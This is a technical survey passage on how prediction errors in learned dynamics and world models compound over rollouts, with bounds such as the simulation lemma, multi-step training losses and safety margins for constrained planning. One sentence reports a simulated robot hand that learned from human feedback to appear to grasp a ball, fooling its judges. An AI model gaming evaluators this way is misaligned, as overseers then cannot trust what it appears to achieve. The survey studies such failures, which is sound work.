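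Collecting fresh data for a world model normally requires acting in the real environment, which risks the collisions that the model failed to predict. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) try to avoid this risk by using human judgements to correct the learned dynamics. A person would compare two imagined rollouts and pick the more physically realistic one. The wording of the question matters because someone asked which rollout does the task better might choose one that reaches the goal by passing through a wall.

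Their method concentrates the comparisons where several models disagree. In mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons were spread evenly. But a program that knew the true dynamics supplied the labels, so the experiment did not test human judgement. The labels also carry little information. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million comparisons to train models from scratch to an error comparable to that from 1,000 observed transitions.

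Observed transitions also record what actually happened next, so an engineer can compare them directly with the model's forecasts, at least in places the robot has visited. There is no such record of what people want. The gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments was correct by definition, and they note that this leaves out any gap between what people label as good and what those people want. They cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The human judges had approved of what they saw, and collecting more labels of the same kind would have repeated the mistake.

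## How small prediction errors grow over many steps

A dynamics model that forecasts a whole trip has to use each prediction as input to the next, so an error in one becomes part of the next one's input. A reward model doesn't usually have this problem, because it scores a finished answer once.

### A rollout, step by step

Suppose the delivery robot is reversing with a trailer, and the state is the trailer's sideways distance from the planned line. This distance grows by 10% per step unless the robot steers against it. The learned model reproduces this growth correctly, but each one-step prediction puts the trailer 1 cm too far to the left. These numbers are invented.

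The real trailer starts on the line and stays there. After one step, the model predicts an offset of 1 cm. The next prediction starts from that offset, which grows to 1.1 cm, and the model adds another 1 cm of error, for a total of 2.1 cm. The predicted offset is 3.3 cm after three steps, 4.6 cm after four and 6.1 cm after five. The model adds the same 1 cm of error at the fifth step as at the first, and the other 5.1 cm comes from starting at the wrong position.

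*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes the same two sources of error, an imperfect model and the inaccurate inputs it receives after the first step. These inputs may even be "fake", meaning states that cannot occur, such as a trailer halfway inside a wall. The training data contain no such states, so the model's predictions from them can be far off. The paper's multi-step model avoids these inputs by predicting several steps ahead directly from the starting state, although *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) notes that such predictions can be harder to learn.

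### How fast the error can grow

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Let $s_t$ be the real state after $t$ steps and $\hat s_t$ the predicted one, with the same actions $a_t$ in both cases. The error $e_t$ is the distance between them. Assume that a single prediction from a true state is off by at most $\varepsilon$. Assume also that the model stretches differences by at most a factor $L$, so that two starting states lead to predictions at most $L$ times as far apart. Then

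$$e_{t+1}\;\le\;\underbrace{\|\hat f(\hat s_t,a_t)-\hat f(s_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{effect of the wrong input}}+\underbrace{\|\hat f(s_t,a_t)-f^*(s_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{one-step error}}\;\le\;L\,e_t+\varepsilon .$$

The rollout starts from the true state, so $e_0=0$. Applying the inequality $H$ times gives

$$e_H\;\le\;\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1})\;=\;\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1},$$

or simply $H\varepsilon$ when $L=1$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, which is 1 cm if the unit is metres, the bound takes these values:

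| $L$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

The reversing trailer has $L=1.1$. When the robot drives forward, the trailer straightens out behind it, and $L$ might be 0.9. At that value, the bound never exceeds 0.10, no matter how long the rollout is.

Better one-step accuracy helps much less when $L$ is above 1. Suppose the robot can tolerate an error of 0.5 m. At $L=1$, cutting $\varepsilon$ from 1 cm to 1 mm extends the usable rollout from 50 steps to 500. At $L=1.1$, the same improvement extends it from 18 steps to 41. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) makes a similar calculation for chaotic systems, in which small differences grow exponentially. Even with a one-step error of one part in ten million, the forecast stays useful for only about ten times the period in which a difference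 grows by a factor of 2.7.

The derivation above uses the learned model's stretch factor, so $\varepsilon$ only has to hold on states the real system visits. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same sum using the stretch factor of the true dynamics. That version also requires the one-step error to be small on the imagined states, which can be far from any data if the rollout drifts.

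### What the bound leaves out

The bound describes the worst case, in which every new error points in the same direction as the accumulated one and the model stretches differences as much as $L$ allows. If $L=1$ and each error of 1 cm is equally likely to point left or right, the typical error after 50 steps is 7 cm, well below the bound of 50 cm. A constant bias reaches the bound, for example when the robot's wheels are slightly smaller than in the model.

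The bound also assumes a fixed sequence of actions. A policy chooses its actions from the state, so the imagined trailer and the real one receive different steering as soon as their positions differ. If the policy steers back by 30% of the current offset at each step, and the model predicts the effect of steering correctly, the difference between their positions is multiplied by $1.1-0.3=0.8$ per step, and the error never exceeds 5 cm. If the policy steers back by 230% of the offset, it overshoots, and the difference grows by 20% per step.

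Sensor readings can reset the error too. A planner that observes the real state before each decision starts its next rollout from there, whereas a long rollout for training a policy gets no such corrections. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (Raghavan and Singh, 2026) measured how much corrections matter on a simulated wheeled robot following a path. The study ranked six methods of estimating the robot's position, first by prediction error and then by how well the robot followed the path using each one. Over 80 steps, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 with sensor corrections at every step and 0.32 with none. Over five steps, it was at least 0.90 in both cases. The study tested position estimators rather than learned dynamics models in a planner, but the result suggests that long uncorrected rollouts are a poor test of a robot that gets frequent sensor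 readings.

### What governs error growth in practice

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) varied properties of the system, the data and the model to find out which ones make prediction errors grow. They trained small neural networks to predict one step, then used them to predict many steps ahead with recorded actions. Their main test system had three state variables and followed a linear rule whose stability they could set with a single number, $\rho$. Differences between states eventually fade if $\rho$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. They also simulated a pole balanced on a cart, a robot arm and a quadrotor, and used recordings from a real Crazyflie quadrotor and a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1.

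Stability had the largest effect on prediction error. When $\rho$ was well below 1, the error soon levelled off, and values below 0.25 all gave similar results. Predictions got worse quickly as $\rho$ approached 1, and above 1 the errors were too large to plot. The results also show how loose the bound can be. At $\rho=0.5$, a single step in such a system can enlarge some differences by a factor of up to 2.5 before they fade, so the bound with $L=2.5$ grows without limit even though the measured error levelled off.

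Other properties had less effect on the rate of growth:

- **Noise:** more randomness in the system raised the error but did not make it compound faster.
- **Number of state variables:** going from 3 to 81 made little difference when the researchers also limited how strongly the system could stretch differences. Without that limit, the error rose rapidly.
- **Data:** on the linear system, the error barely improved after the first ten training trajectories. On the simulated robots, one-step error fell as the controllers brought the robot close to its target, and Lambert and colleagues concluded that accuracy follows the distribution of the training data, which may not match the task.
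- **Model:** network size mattered little on the linear system. On the robots, the type of model did matter, but the best type differed from one robot to another.

When Lambert and colleagues had the policy choose each action from the predicted state, instead of using recorded actions, the prediction error rose about tenfold on all three simulated robots. Planners that test a policy in a model also choose actions from predicted states, so a model's accuracy on recorded actions can overstate how well it will predict during planning.

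Lambert and colleagues report that the error usually levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control. On the linear system, a model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural network. This was partly because each trajectory in that test had its own random response to actions, which no model could have learned. Removing the actions cut the error about a hundredfold.

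*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of world model on simulated physics and other tasks. The type that predicts each state only from the previous one had relatively low short-term error, but its error grew exponentially. The errors of the other three types, which included a transformer and a diffusion model, grew less.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BeJEPA*, tested a one-step model on data from a physical humanoid robot, running it for up to 64 steps of 20 milliseconds each without new observations. The average squared error in the model's internal features grew roughly in proportion to time. Its forecasts of position and heading stayed fairly close for about eight steps, or 160 milliseconds, and then drifted substantially. The model learned from simulated experience, so part of the drift may come from differences between the simulator and the real robot.

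### How a position error becomes a missed collision

A collision cost is 0 until the robot touches something and 1 once it does. If the model predicts that the trailer will clear a wall by 5 cm, a 4 cm error doesn't change the cost, but a 6 cm error toward the wall means a collision that the model didn't predict. In the reversing example, the error passes 5 cm at the fifth step. The same error would be harmless in an empty room. A limit on state error therefore doesn't by itself limit the error in total cost.

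Physical contact makes the state hard to predict. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) simulated a 10 cm cube thrown at the floor. If the cube lands on a corner, a tiny difference in the position of its centre of mass decides which way it tips, so two almost identical throws can end far apart. A stiff impact also changes the cube's velocity almost instantly, which is hard for neural networks to model because they tend to fit smooth curves.

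The researchers compared stiff and soft contact in throws of a cube without motors, using rollouts of 50 steps, about a third of a second. Networks trained on 5,000 stiff throws predicted worse than networks trained on 50 soft ones. Some of this difficulty is unavoidable, because even the exact simulator made larger errors on stiff contact when it started from noisy measurements. But the simulator's errors were at least ten times smaller than the networks'. Contact between real objects is usually stiffer than in these tests, where even the stiffest setting let the cube sink 12 mm into the floor.

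*ContactNets* (2020) describes a network that missed the jump in velocity at impact and predicted that an object would sink well into the ground. A network that spreads this jump over several steps predicts a gentle contact, so if a constraint limits the number of hard impacts, the network could miss them.

A model can also miss a hazard by averaging over two possible futures. Suppose a person ahead of the robot is about to step 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right, with equal probability. A network trained to minimize squared error, with one predicted state as its output, learns to predict the average, which is that the person stays in the middle. If the robot plans to pass 1 m to the left, the model predicts a clear path, although the real chance of a collision is 50%. Passing on the right looks just as safe and is just as dangerous. In symbols, the model computes the cost of the average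 next state $s'$ when the planner needs the average cost:

$$c\big(\mathbb{E}[s']\big)=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[c(s')\big]=0.5 .$$

A model that samples complete futures would predict a collision in half of them. A model that predicts a range of outcomes can still miss the collision if the rollout keeps only their average at each step. Lambert and colleagues used this kind of rollout for the probabilistic models they tested. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists branching futures and abrupt changes in dynamics among the reasons that long rollouts without new observations are fragile.

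Li and colleagues suggest that, over long rollouts, the three models with slower error growth gradually lose information about the particular trajectory and rely instead on what they have learned about the dynamics in general. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, slow error growth could make a model look safer than it is. Most recorded trips of the delivery robot end without a collision, so a model that loses information about the trailer and predicts a typical trip would predict no collision.

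### Compounding and exploitation

Prediction errors build up over a rollout even when no optimizer chooses the actions, such as when an engineer replays recorded actions or draws new ones at random. The errors can make predicted clearance either too small or too large. The model that places the trailer too far to the left predicts too little clearance from a wall on the left and too much from a wall on the right.

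A planner exploits these errors by favoring plans that they make look better, so a planner that can choose between the two sides is more likely to accept a tight pass beside the right-hand wall. Exploitation can also occur without compounding, as in the single design decisions that Thind and colleagues studied.

Longer rollouts usually produce a wider spread of errors, which makes a false pass more likely, as in the example of the twenty plans over budget.

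To tell compounding errors from the effect of the planner's selection, an engineer can compare predicted and measured cost on two sets of action sequences of the same length, one drawn at random and one chosen by the planner. Large errors in both directions on the random set point to compounding. If the model underestimates cost much more often on the planner's set, selection is probably adding to the problem, though the planner may also have moved into places where the model is biased. It is safer to start this test in a separate, trusted simulator than on a real robot.

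## Training models to predict several steps ahead

Engineers usually train a dynamics model on recorded states, but during a rollout most of its inputs are its own predictions. Talvitie (2014), in *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts*, calls this a mismatch between training and use, and says that such a model has in a sense overfit to the real world. Training methods designed to remove this mismatch often make predictions over many steps more accurate, but there is little evidence on whether they prevent constraint violations.

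### Training on the model's own predictions

Talvitie's main example is a golf game drawn in black and white pixels. The player chooses when to hit a ball, which knocks down a wall, bounces back and rolls towards a pit with a sliding cover. If the cover is in the right place, the ball crosses and the player scores 1. Otherwise the ball falls in. The model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous two images, and the patch is slightly too narrow to show whether the ball is next to a wall. The model therefore sometimes predicts a stray black pixel beside the ball. No real image contains such a pixel, so the model's later predictions around it are guesses, and noise soon obscures the ball.

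Talvitie's remedy, "hallucinated replay", replaces some recorded inputs with model-generated images and keeps the real next image as the target. The retrained model still produced the stray pixel, but it had learned that a lone black pixel should turn white at the next step. A planner using this model played almost perfectly. The planner did no better than random actions when it used a model trained only on real images, even though that model's one-step predictions were at least as accurate.

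Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, proposed a similar method called Data as Demonstrator. It trains a model on recorded transitions, then rolls the model out from the start of each recorded trip. It pairs every predicted state with the real state one step later, adds these pairs to the data, retrains the model and repeats. At the end, it keeps the version with the lowest error on separate trips. With squared error, each round minimizes a loss of the form

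$$\sum_t\|\hat f(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\|^2+\sum_t\|\hat f(\hat s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\|^2 ,$$

where $\hat s_t$ is a state that an earlier version of the model predicted. The method needs no new experience, which is an advantage when it would be dangerous to drive a physical system into the states where the model needs correcting.

*Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification* (Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues) tested the method on recordings of a real slot car, with its position on the track given as a number from 0 to 1. In one run, the method cut the typical error 300 steps ahead from 0.54 to 0.03. The original model had enlarged some differences between states by 1.2% per step, or 38-fold over 300 steps, and the retrained model did not. In a second run, where the original model was already accurate, the error fell only from 0.0087 to 0.0079, and the original model was better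 at some horizons. *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to systems under active control and tested it on physical robots.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows that this kind of training can penalize even a perfect model when the environment is random. Suppose a coin landed heads in the recording, but the model samples tails. The method then trains the model to predict heads from tails, although a coin that has landed stays as it is. Similarly, if a person may step left or right, some training pairs would show the person jumping from one side to the other. According to Talvitie, the problem affects any method that compares sampled rollouts with real ones. It can occur even in a deterministic environment if a random policy picks different actions in the model and in reality.

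### A loss over several horizons

Data as Demonstrator treats the predicted inputs as fixed, so training ignores how a change to the model would alter them. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, instead differentiate through the whole rollout. Their loss is

$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{h}\alpha_j\,\|\hat s_{t+j}-s_{t+j}\|^2,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{h}\alpha_j=1,$$

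where $\hat s_{t+j}$ is the result of applying the model $j$ times from the recorded state $s_t$, using the recorded actions. With $h=1$ this is the ordinary one-step loss.

Errors usually grow along a rollout, so the last steps would dominate the loss if all steps had equal weight. The researchers made the weight $\alpha_j$ proportional to $\beta^j$ and searched for the $\beta$ that gave the best predictions. For $h=10$, the best $\beta$ averaged about 0.5, which puts 94% of the weight on the first four steps.

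Benechehab and colleagues trained models on eight datasets from three simulated systems: a pole on a cart, a swimming snake and a running cheetah. They added measurement noise of up to 5% of each variable's range and scored predictions from 1 to 50 steps ahead. With noise, training with the multi-step loss clearly beat one-step training on most datasets, and the advantage often grew with the noise, likely because several noisy measurements of the same motion contain more information than one.

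The better predictions did little to improve control. On one cart-pole dataset, where scores above 800 counted as success, the policy trained with the one-step model scored nearly 700. Without noise, losses with $h=2$ and $h=4$ scored slightly higher, but $h=10$ did not. With 1% noise, every model scored much lower, and the versions tuned for prediction did no better than the one-step model. Only tuning the weights directly for reward gave a gain, and it was marginal.

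Long rollouts can also produce very large or very small gradients. If a model multiplies the state by $a$ at each step, its 50-step prediction from a state of 1 is $a^{50}$, which changes at a rate of $50a^{49}$ as $a$ changes. That rate is about 5,300 at $a=1.1$, 0.29 at $a=0.9$ and practically zero at $a=0.5$. In an unstable system, a small change to the model can therefore change the loss greatly, while in a very stable one the distant steps provide almost no training signal. The loss can also have more than one minimum. For example, a loss on the second step alone depends only on $a^2$, so $a=0.78$ and $a=-0.78$ fit equally well.

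Training a model to predict distant steps can make its next-step predictions less accurate. In a small network with two parameters, Benechehab and colleagues got the best one-step predictions from the ordinary one-step loss, but the best average over both steps came from moving a quarter of the weight to the second step. Giving up one-step accuracy for a better average is a poor choice for a robot that replans at every step if its safety depends mostly on the first few predictions.

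In a random environment, a model trained with squared error also tends to predict the average of the possible futures, and this problem gets worse as the horizon lengthens. Benechehab and colleagues also tried a model that predicts a range of outcomes. They found its long-range predictions inaccurate and suspect that it underestimated its uncertainty.

### Predicting the state after several actions directly

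The multi-step model of Asadi and colleagues, which never takes its own output as input, consists of $H$ separate functions, one for each number of steps $h$ from 1 to $H$:

$$\hat s_{t+h}=\hat T_h(s_t,\,a_t,\dots,a_{t+h-1}).$$

A rollout still needs the intermediate states, because the policy chooses its actions from them. Asadi and colleagues use the prediction for $h-1$ steps to choose the next action, then predict $h$ steps ahead from the starting state. A wrong intermediate state can lead to a wrong action, but the model doesn't take that state as input for its next prediction.

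Asadi and colleagues also compare bounds on the error in predicted total reward. The bound for a one-step model includes the prediction error at step $h$ once for each of the $H-h$ steps that follow, while the bound for the direct model includes it only once. If every prediction had the same error $\varepsilon$, the totals for $H=8$ would be $28\varepsilon$ and $7\varepsilon$, each multiplied by how sharply reward changes with the state. The direct model's advantage shrinks if eight-step predictions are harder to learn than one-step predictions. They argue that the difficulty grows slowly with $h$, but they assume that the model fits its training data equally well at every horizon. Their main theory also assumes a deterministic environment.

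On three simulated control tasks, with $H=8$ and results averaged over 100 runs, the direct model scored at least as well as the one-step model and was more accurate over longer horizons. Training $H$ functions takes $H$ times as much computation, though the total running time was always less than double.

A direct model depends heavily on which action sequences the data contain. With four possible actions, there are 65,536 sequences of eight actions, and recorded trips include few of them. A one-step model can combine transitions from different trips, whereas a direct model has to generalize to the whole sequence at once. A planner that searches widely will often propose sequences that are not in the data.

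The recorded actions may also be reactions to events. Suppose a person steps in front of the delivery robot on 10% of trips, and the human operator who drove it for the recordings always braked in time. No one stepped out on the recorded trips without braking, so a direct model learns that driving on never causes a collision. A robot that commits to driving on would hit someone on 10% of trips. A one-step model would predict that a person might appear, although its training data would not show what happens if the robot then keeps going.

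Some sequence and diffusion models predict a whole trajectory at once. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a plausible sequence of states remains. It can generate several distinct futures instead of blurring them into an average. The diffusion model Li and colleagues tested accumulated error relatively slowly. But if such a model predicts from a full list of recorded actions, it can learn the same false lesson about braking.

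### Whether better forecasts prevent violations

Training a model for multi-step accuracy can prevent it from missing some hazards. Talvitie's 2017 paper describes a shooting game in which the model cannot determine which way the bullseye on each target is moving. The resulting errors spread through the image until whole targets vanish from the rollout, even though the model has the lowest one-step error possible for its type. If the targets were obstacles, the planner would treat a path through them as clear. A model of the same type trained for multi-step accuracy makes the same initial errors but keeps the targets in place.

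The cost function also has to score the flawed states that the model still predicts. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, points out that a reward function can be correct on every real state and still return any value for a state that never occurs. He trains the reward function on predicted states, using the reward recorded at the same step of the real rollout. An engineer could train a cost function the same way, so that a predicted state with a blurred obstacle would still count as a collision if the robot hit the real obstacle. This works only for hazards that appear in the recordings.

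Multi-step training can greatly reduce a model's average error without reducing the errors that lead to constraint violations. Suppose a planner compares 200 routes, all with a real cost of 30 against a budget of 25, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5. Multi-step training reduces the standard deviation to 1 on the 180 routes that resemble recorded trips but leaves it at 5 on the other 20. The mean squared error falls by 86%, but the chance that the model predicts a cost within budget for at least one route is still 97% because of the 20 unfamiliar routes.

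*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* changes the optimizer rather than the model. It regularizes the plans with a second network trained on the same trajectories as the model.

Training on a model's own predictions can also create optimistic errors. On one recorded trip, the reversing trailer stayed exactly on its line while the model predicted offsets of 1, 2.1 and 3.3 cm. Data as Demonstrator would add a training pair in which an offset of 2.1 cm becomes 0 at the next step, but a real offset of 2.1 cm would grow to 2.3 cm. If the data contain equal numbers of pairs of both kinds, a network trained on squared error will predict about 1.2 cm. Its rollouts will match the recorded trip better, but it will predict that a real offset shrinks when it grows. Beside a wall, the model could therefore fail to predict a collision. Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues acknowledge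 that the added pairs can conflict, in which case the method may fail to find a good model.

Their slot-car tests measured only prediction error. Talvitie's golf experiments and the studies by Asadi and colleagues and by Benechehab and colleagues also measured reward, but none of them set a cost budget or counted violations. The golf game comes closest to a safety test, since a near-perfect score means the ball rarely fell into the pit. However, the planner had no cost limit and had to time only one decision. A direct test would give the same constrained planner a one-step model and a multi-step model trained on the same data, then compare how often its plans exceed the budget in the real environment under each model.

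## Bounds that connect model error to real cost

An accurate model helps with safety only if its accuracy limits how far real cost can rise above the cost the model predicts. The standard result of this kind, the simulation lemma, converts a bound on the model's one-step error into a bound on the gap between real and predicted total cost. An engineer can use that bound as a safety margin, but for most learned models it is too wide to be useful.

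### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* while studying how many actions an agent must take to learn a nearly optimal policy. Their version was about reward, and Ma and colleagues later adapted it to cost.

The lemma usually measures one-step error by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next state $s'$,

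$$D_{\text{TV}}(P,Q)=\max_E|P(E)-Q(E)|=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|P(s')-Q(s')| .$$

The total variation between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Suppose the delivery robot has a 0.10 probability of touching the pillar at the next step, and otherwise ends up in one particular clear position. If the model predicts the same two outcomes but gives contact a probability of 0.05, the total variation is 0.05.

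Now suppose that the cost function is known and its values lie between 0 and $c_{\max}$. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the model's prediction is within $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution in total variation. Then for every policy $\pi$,

$$|C(\pi,f^*)-C(\pi,\hat f)|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, appears squared because the model can make an error at every step and each error can affect the cost of all later steps.

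The proof replaces the model's transitions with real ones, one at a time. Let $C_k$ be the expected cost of a rollout that follows the true dynamics for its first $k$ transitions and the model afterward. Then $C_0$ is the imagined cost, and $C_k$ approaches the real cost as $k$ grows. The real cost minus the imagined cost is therefore the sum of the differences $C_{k+1}-C_k$ over all $k \ge 0$.

The rollouts behind $C_k$ and $C_{k+1}$ differ in a single transition, after which both follow the model. Let $P$ and $\hat P$ be the true and predicted distributions for that transition, and let $\hat V(s')$ be the model's predicted cost from $s'$ onwards. Then

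$$C_{k+1}-C_k=\gamma^{k+1}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\hat V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\hat V(s')\Big],$$

where the outer average is over the states and actions reached after $k$ real transitions. The values of $\hat V$ lie between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If a function's values lie between 0 and $M$, its averages under two distributions differ by at most $M$ times their total variation. Each replacement therefore changes the cost by at most $\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon\,c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and adding these limits over all $k$ gives the lemma.

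*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses a similar argument for cost and allows the simulator to start from different states than the real system. A total variation distance of 0.01 between the starting distributions can add another 1 to the gap when $\gamma=0.99$ and $c_{\max}=1$.

### Using the lemma as a safety margin

Let $B$ be the right-hand side of the lemma. A policy with an imagined cost of at most $d-B$ has a real cost of at most $d$, so lowering the limit inside the model by $B$ guarantees that any policy meeting it stays within the real budget.

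With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $c_{\max}=1$, the margin is 0.09 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 9.9 at $\gamma=0.99$. At the longer horizon, a budget of 25 becomes a limit of 15.1 on imagined cost. With an error of just over 0.0025, the margin would use up the whole budget, so even a policy with no imagined cost would fail the check.

This margin does not have to grow with the number of plans a planner compares, because the limit on one-step error covers every state and action. In the example of the twenty plans over budget, by contrast, more search made a false pass more likely because each plan was another chance for a large optimistic error.

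That requirement is also the lemma's main weakness. Luo and colleagues note that a bound on the largest error over all states and actions is hard to achieve or check in practice, since it has to cover actions that nobody has tried. They also give a version that averages the error over the training data, but it needs an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

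An error of 0.001 is hard to reach even with plentiful data. If an action has two equally likely outcomes and an engineer estimates their probabilities by counting, the average error falls to 0.001 only after about 160,000 observations of that one state and action.

The margin also covers harmless errors. The lemma bounds the size of the gap but not its sign, so a model that overestimates every hazard needs the same margin as one that misses them.

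### The tightest possible version

Lobel and Parr (2024) found in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the original bound overcounts model error. It adds another $\varepsilon$ of misplaced probability at every step, for a total of $t\varepsilon$ after $t$ steps. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the total would be 200% after 200 steps, although a model can misplace at most 100%.

They instead track how much probability the real and predicted distributions still share. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the shared part survives each step, so at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. In the example, at most 87% of the probability is misplaced after 200 steps. If all the misplaced probability incurs the maximum cost in reality and none in the model, the gap is

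$$c_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big)=\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)} .$$

This replaces one factor of $1-\gamma$ in the original denominator with a larger number. The difference is small when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1-\gamma$, but it grows quickly after that. With $c_{\max}=1$, the two margins compare as follows:

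| $\gamma$ | $\varepsilon$ | Largest possible cost | Original margin | Tight margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 100 | 990 | 91 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |

The original margin can be many times the largest possible cost, while the new margin never exceeds it. For the budget of 25, though, the new margin only raises the limit on imagined cost from 15.1 to 16.0.

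Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller bound follows from the same assumptions. Their two-state example is easy to adapt to safety. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of getting jammed against the pillar, where it stays and incurs a cost of 1 per step, but the model predicts this never happens. At $\gamma=0.99$, the imagined cost is 0 and the real cost is 9.0, which is exactly the tight margin.

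Many tasks set a budget for a whole episode without discounting. For $H$ steps, the original bound becomes $c_{\max}\,\varepsilon H(H-1)/2$, and Lobel and Parr tighten this version too. One common benchmark for simulated robots has 1,000-step episodes, a budget of 25, and a cost of at most 1 per step. To keep the margin below 25, the one-step error would have to be below about 0.00005 under either bound.

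*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this tightness result that further gains have to come from changing how the model learns, not from refining the analysis. However, the result does not rule out bounds that use more information than a single number $\varepsilon$, such as where the model's errors occur and how much they affect cost.

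### Continuous positions

Total variation ignores distance. If the robot moves to an exact position and the model predicts a point 1 mm away, the two distributions have no outcome in common, so the total variation is 1, the same as for an error of 10 m. Randomness in the robot's motion reduces the margin only a little. If the real position varies with a standard deviation of 1 cm and the model predicts the right spread but a mean that is off by 1 mm, the total variation is about 0.04. At $\gamma=0.99$, the tight margin is still 80 out of a possible 100.

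*On Training in Imagination* (2026) measures the error as a distance between states instead. It assumes deterministic dynamics that stretch differences between states or actions by at most a factor $L$, and a policy whose actions change by at most $L_\pi$ times the change in the state. If the cost function is known and changes by at most $L_c$ per unit of distance, the paper's bound for reward carries over to cost as

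$$|C(\pi,f^*)-C(\pi,\hat f)|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma L_c(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the largest one-step error. The bound applies only if $\gamma L(1+L_\pi)$ is below 1.

The reversing trailer fails this condition. Its offset grows by 10% per step, and the policy steers back by 30% of the offset, so $L=1.1$ and $L_\pi=0.3$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the product is 1.42. The steering actually shrinks any difference to 80% of its size at each step, but the bound is calculated as if every reaction of the policy could enlarge the difference. A collision cost causes another problem because it jumps at the moment of contact, so it has no finite $L_c$. An engineer would have to replace it with a cost that rises smoothly as the robot approaches the pillar.

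### An exact account of the gap

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, train teams of agents inside a world model that also predicts cost. They start from an exact formula for the gap between real and imagined cost over the $H$ steps of an imagined rollout:

$$C_H(\pi,f^*)-C_H(\pi,\hat f)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(B_c(t)+\gamma B_V(t)\big).$$

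The term $B_c(t)$ is the cost predictor's bias, which is the average of the current step's real cost minus its predicted cost. The term $B_V(t)$ is the model's bias in predicting the remaining cost. It equals the model's estimate of the remaining cost averaged over the real next states, minus the same estimate averaged over the predicted next states. Both biases are averages over the states that the real system visits under the policy. If the cost function is known, $B_c(t)$ is zero and the formula is the sum from the proof of the simulation lemma, before worst-case bounds replace its terms.

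In an invented example, a robot makes a two-step trip without discounting. The first step has zero cost and leads to a narrow gap with probability 0.2, but the model predicts 0.1. The expected cost in the gap is 0.6, but the model predicts 0.5. The other route has zero cost. The real cost is therefore $0.2\times0.6=0.12$, while the predicted cost is $0.1\times0.5=0.05$. The error in predicting where the robot goes accounts for $(0.2-0.1)\times0.5=0.05$ of the 0.07 difference, and the error in predicting the cost in the gap accounts for $0.2\times(0.6-0.5)=0.02$.

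Errors with opposite signs cancel in this formula, and confusing two states with the same remaining cost adds nothing to the total. The simulation lemma's bound includes both kinds of error at full size.

In a University of Washington lecture on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson gives an exact identity that instead averages over the states visited in the model and uses the true remaining value, which an engineer doesn't know. Shmueli and Shperberg's version needs only the model's estimate of remaining cost, but the states must come from real trips made with the policy in question. An engineer who has those trips can measure the real cost directly, so this version is more useful for finding which part of the model caused the gap than for predicting the gap.

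To get a margin, Shmueli and Shperberg replace the biases with limits on their size. If the cost predictor's average bias is at most $\varepsilon_c$ and the average total variation of the transitions is at most $\varepsilon_P$, the margin for 14 steps at $\gamma=0.99$ is

$$13.1\,\varepsilon_c+83.2\,c_{\max}\,\varepsilon_P .$$

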